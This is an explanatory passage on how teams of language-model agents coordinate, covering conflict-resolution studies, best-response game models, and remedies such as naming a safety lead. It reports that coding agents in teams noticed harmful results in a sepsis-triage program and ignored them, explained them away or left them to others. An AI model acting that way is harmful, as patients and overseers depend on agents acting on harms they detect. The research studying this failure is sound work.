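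Newer models can divide up work quite well when the conflict is narrow. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents had to settle 8,511 conflicts over who does what, 82% of them between two agents. Five of the seven models agreed on a resolution in the first round more than 90% of the time, while two Llama models did so 71% and 61% of the time. For every model, the team finished 0.28 to 2.76 steps sooner on average than under a fixed rule favouring the agent with the lowest number. However, agreement didn't guarantee speed. Qwen2.5-VL agents agreed on 96% of their conflicts, but they had more than twice as many conflicts as Gemma 4 agents and took longer to finish.

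### When nobody takes responsibility

The best-response model assumes that every agent acts on the team's whole objective. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, show how this assumption can fail even when the agents know that objective. They compared single Claude agents with teams of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both.

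Teams caught fewer cases than single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview and about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 and 5 points for two less capable models. The gap doesn't always grow with capability, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, 3 points, on a second task, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation.

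Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Coders in a team were less likely to test the complete program, and when they noticed harmful results they were more likely to ignore them, explain them away or leave them to someone else. Averaged across models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points. These behaviours accounted for much less of the gap on the news task.

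This evidence is strong but not conclusive. A regression can't rule out other differences between the runs that affected both the behaviour and the score. The language model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, although its instructions required a direct quotation for every behaviour it recorded.

Best-response dynamics can produce this kind of neglect, alternating with rounds of duplicated work. Suppose a safety check adds 10 to the team's payoff if at least one agent does it, but each agent that does it reduces the payoff by 1. If none of eight coders checked in the last round, each could raise the payoff by 9 by checking alone. All eight therefore check, and the payoff is 2. Each then sees that the others checked, so all eight stop and the payoff falls to 0.

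The model can't account for neglect that continues while everyone can see it, because any one coder could improve the outcome by checking. One of the model's premises must therefore have failed. The coders may have been pursuing the quality of their own modules, assuming somebody else was checking, or treating the rest of the program as off limits. Srinivasan and colleagues found that agents tended to stay within their assigned tasks even after noticing harm. The coders were able to edit other modules, but they seem not to have thought they should.

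The sepsis task also departs from the model because its two goals conflict and the instructions don't say how to weigh them, so there is no single W. A team that catches fewer cases also spends less, so calling this a failure requires a judgement about which goal matters more. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's choice as their standard.

### Roles, messages and forethought

Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the sepsis detection rate by an average of 26 percentage points. Adding a written safety specification increased the gain to 32 points, and the combination was the most reliable remedy across models and tasks. Making every coder personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap.

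In the checking game, naming a lead gives the team an equilibrium to aim for, in which one agent checks and the other seven have no reason to. A rule that gives every agent the same duty leaves them still interchangeable. Clear ownership also helped the coding agents. One of the seven small programs had instructions that specified what each module was responsible for, and all four runs on it succeeded even when the coordinator applied every edit at once.

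Messages can break symmetry too, but only if they lead agents to do different things. Two coding agents that both announce "I'll remove the discount" have not coordinated, and they still haven't if both then offer to keep it. The team needs a rule for which agent changes its plan, or one agent has to speak first. A group chat improved results on the sepsis task only partially, and only for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

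In the experiments by Lorè and colleagues, having both agents send each other one sentence at the same time before each round cut the average rate of switching from 64% to 19% and raised payoffs. But in the Harmony game the agents only needed to stick with the same good action, so this result doesn't show that simultaneous messages help a team divide up work.

Forethought alone can fail for the same reason. Two identical taxis that reason from the same history, with no randomness, always make the same trip, as they can in fictitious play, so each keeps mispredicting the other. Kang's theorem doesn't apply to them because it assumes that predictions become accurate. In Riedl's guessing game, asking agents to think about the others gave no consistent benefit beyond that of personas, which make the agents differ from the start. Qwen3 agents often recognised that the group was oscillating but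 got stuck reasoning endlessly about what the others would do, so Riedl had to add an instruction to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering.

Language models can also write code that uses inertia as a remedy. In *RELIC* (2026), they wrote programs for agents that had to choose different colours from their neighbours. The programs used random numbers so that only some of the agents in conflict moved at each step. One program also adapted the revision rate, making agents less likely to move when many of their neighbours were changing colour.
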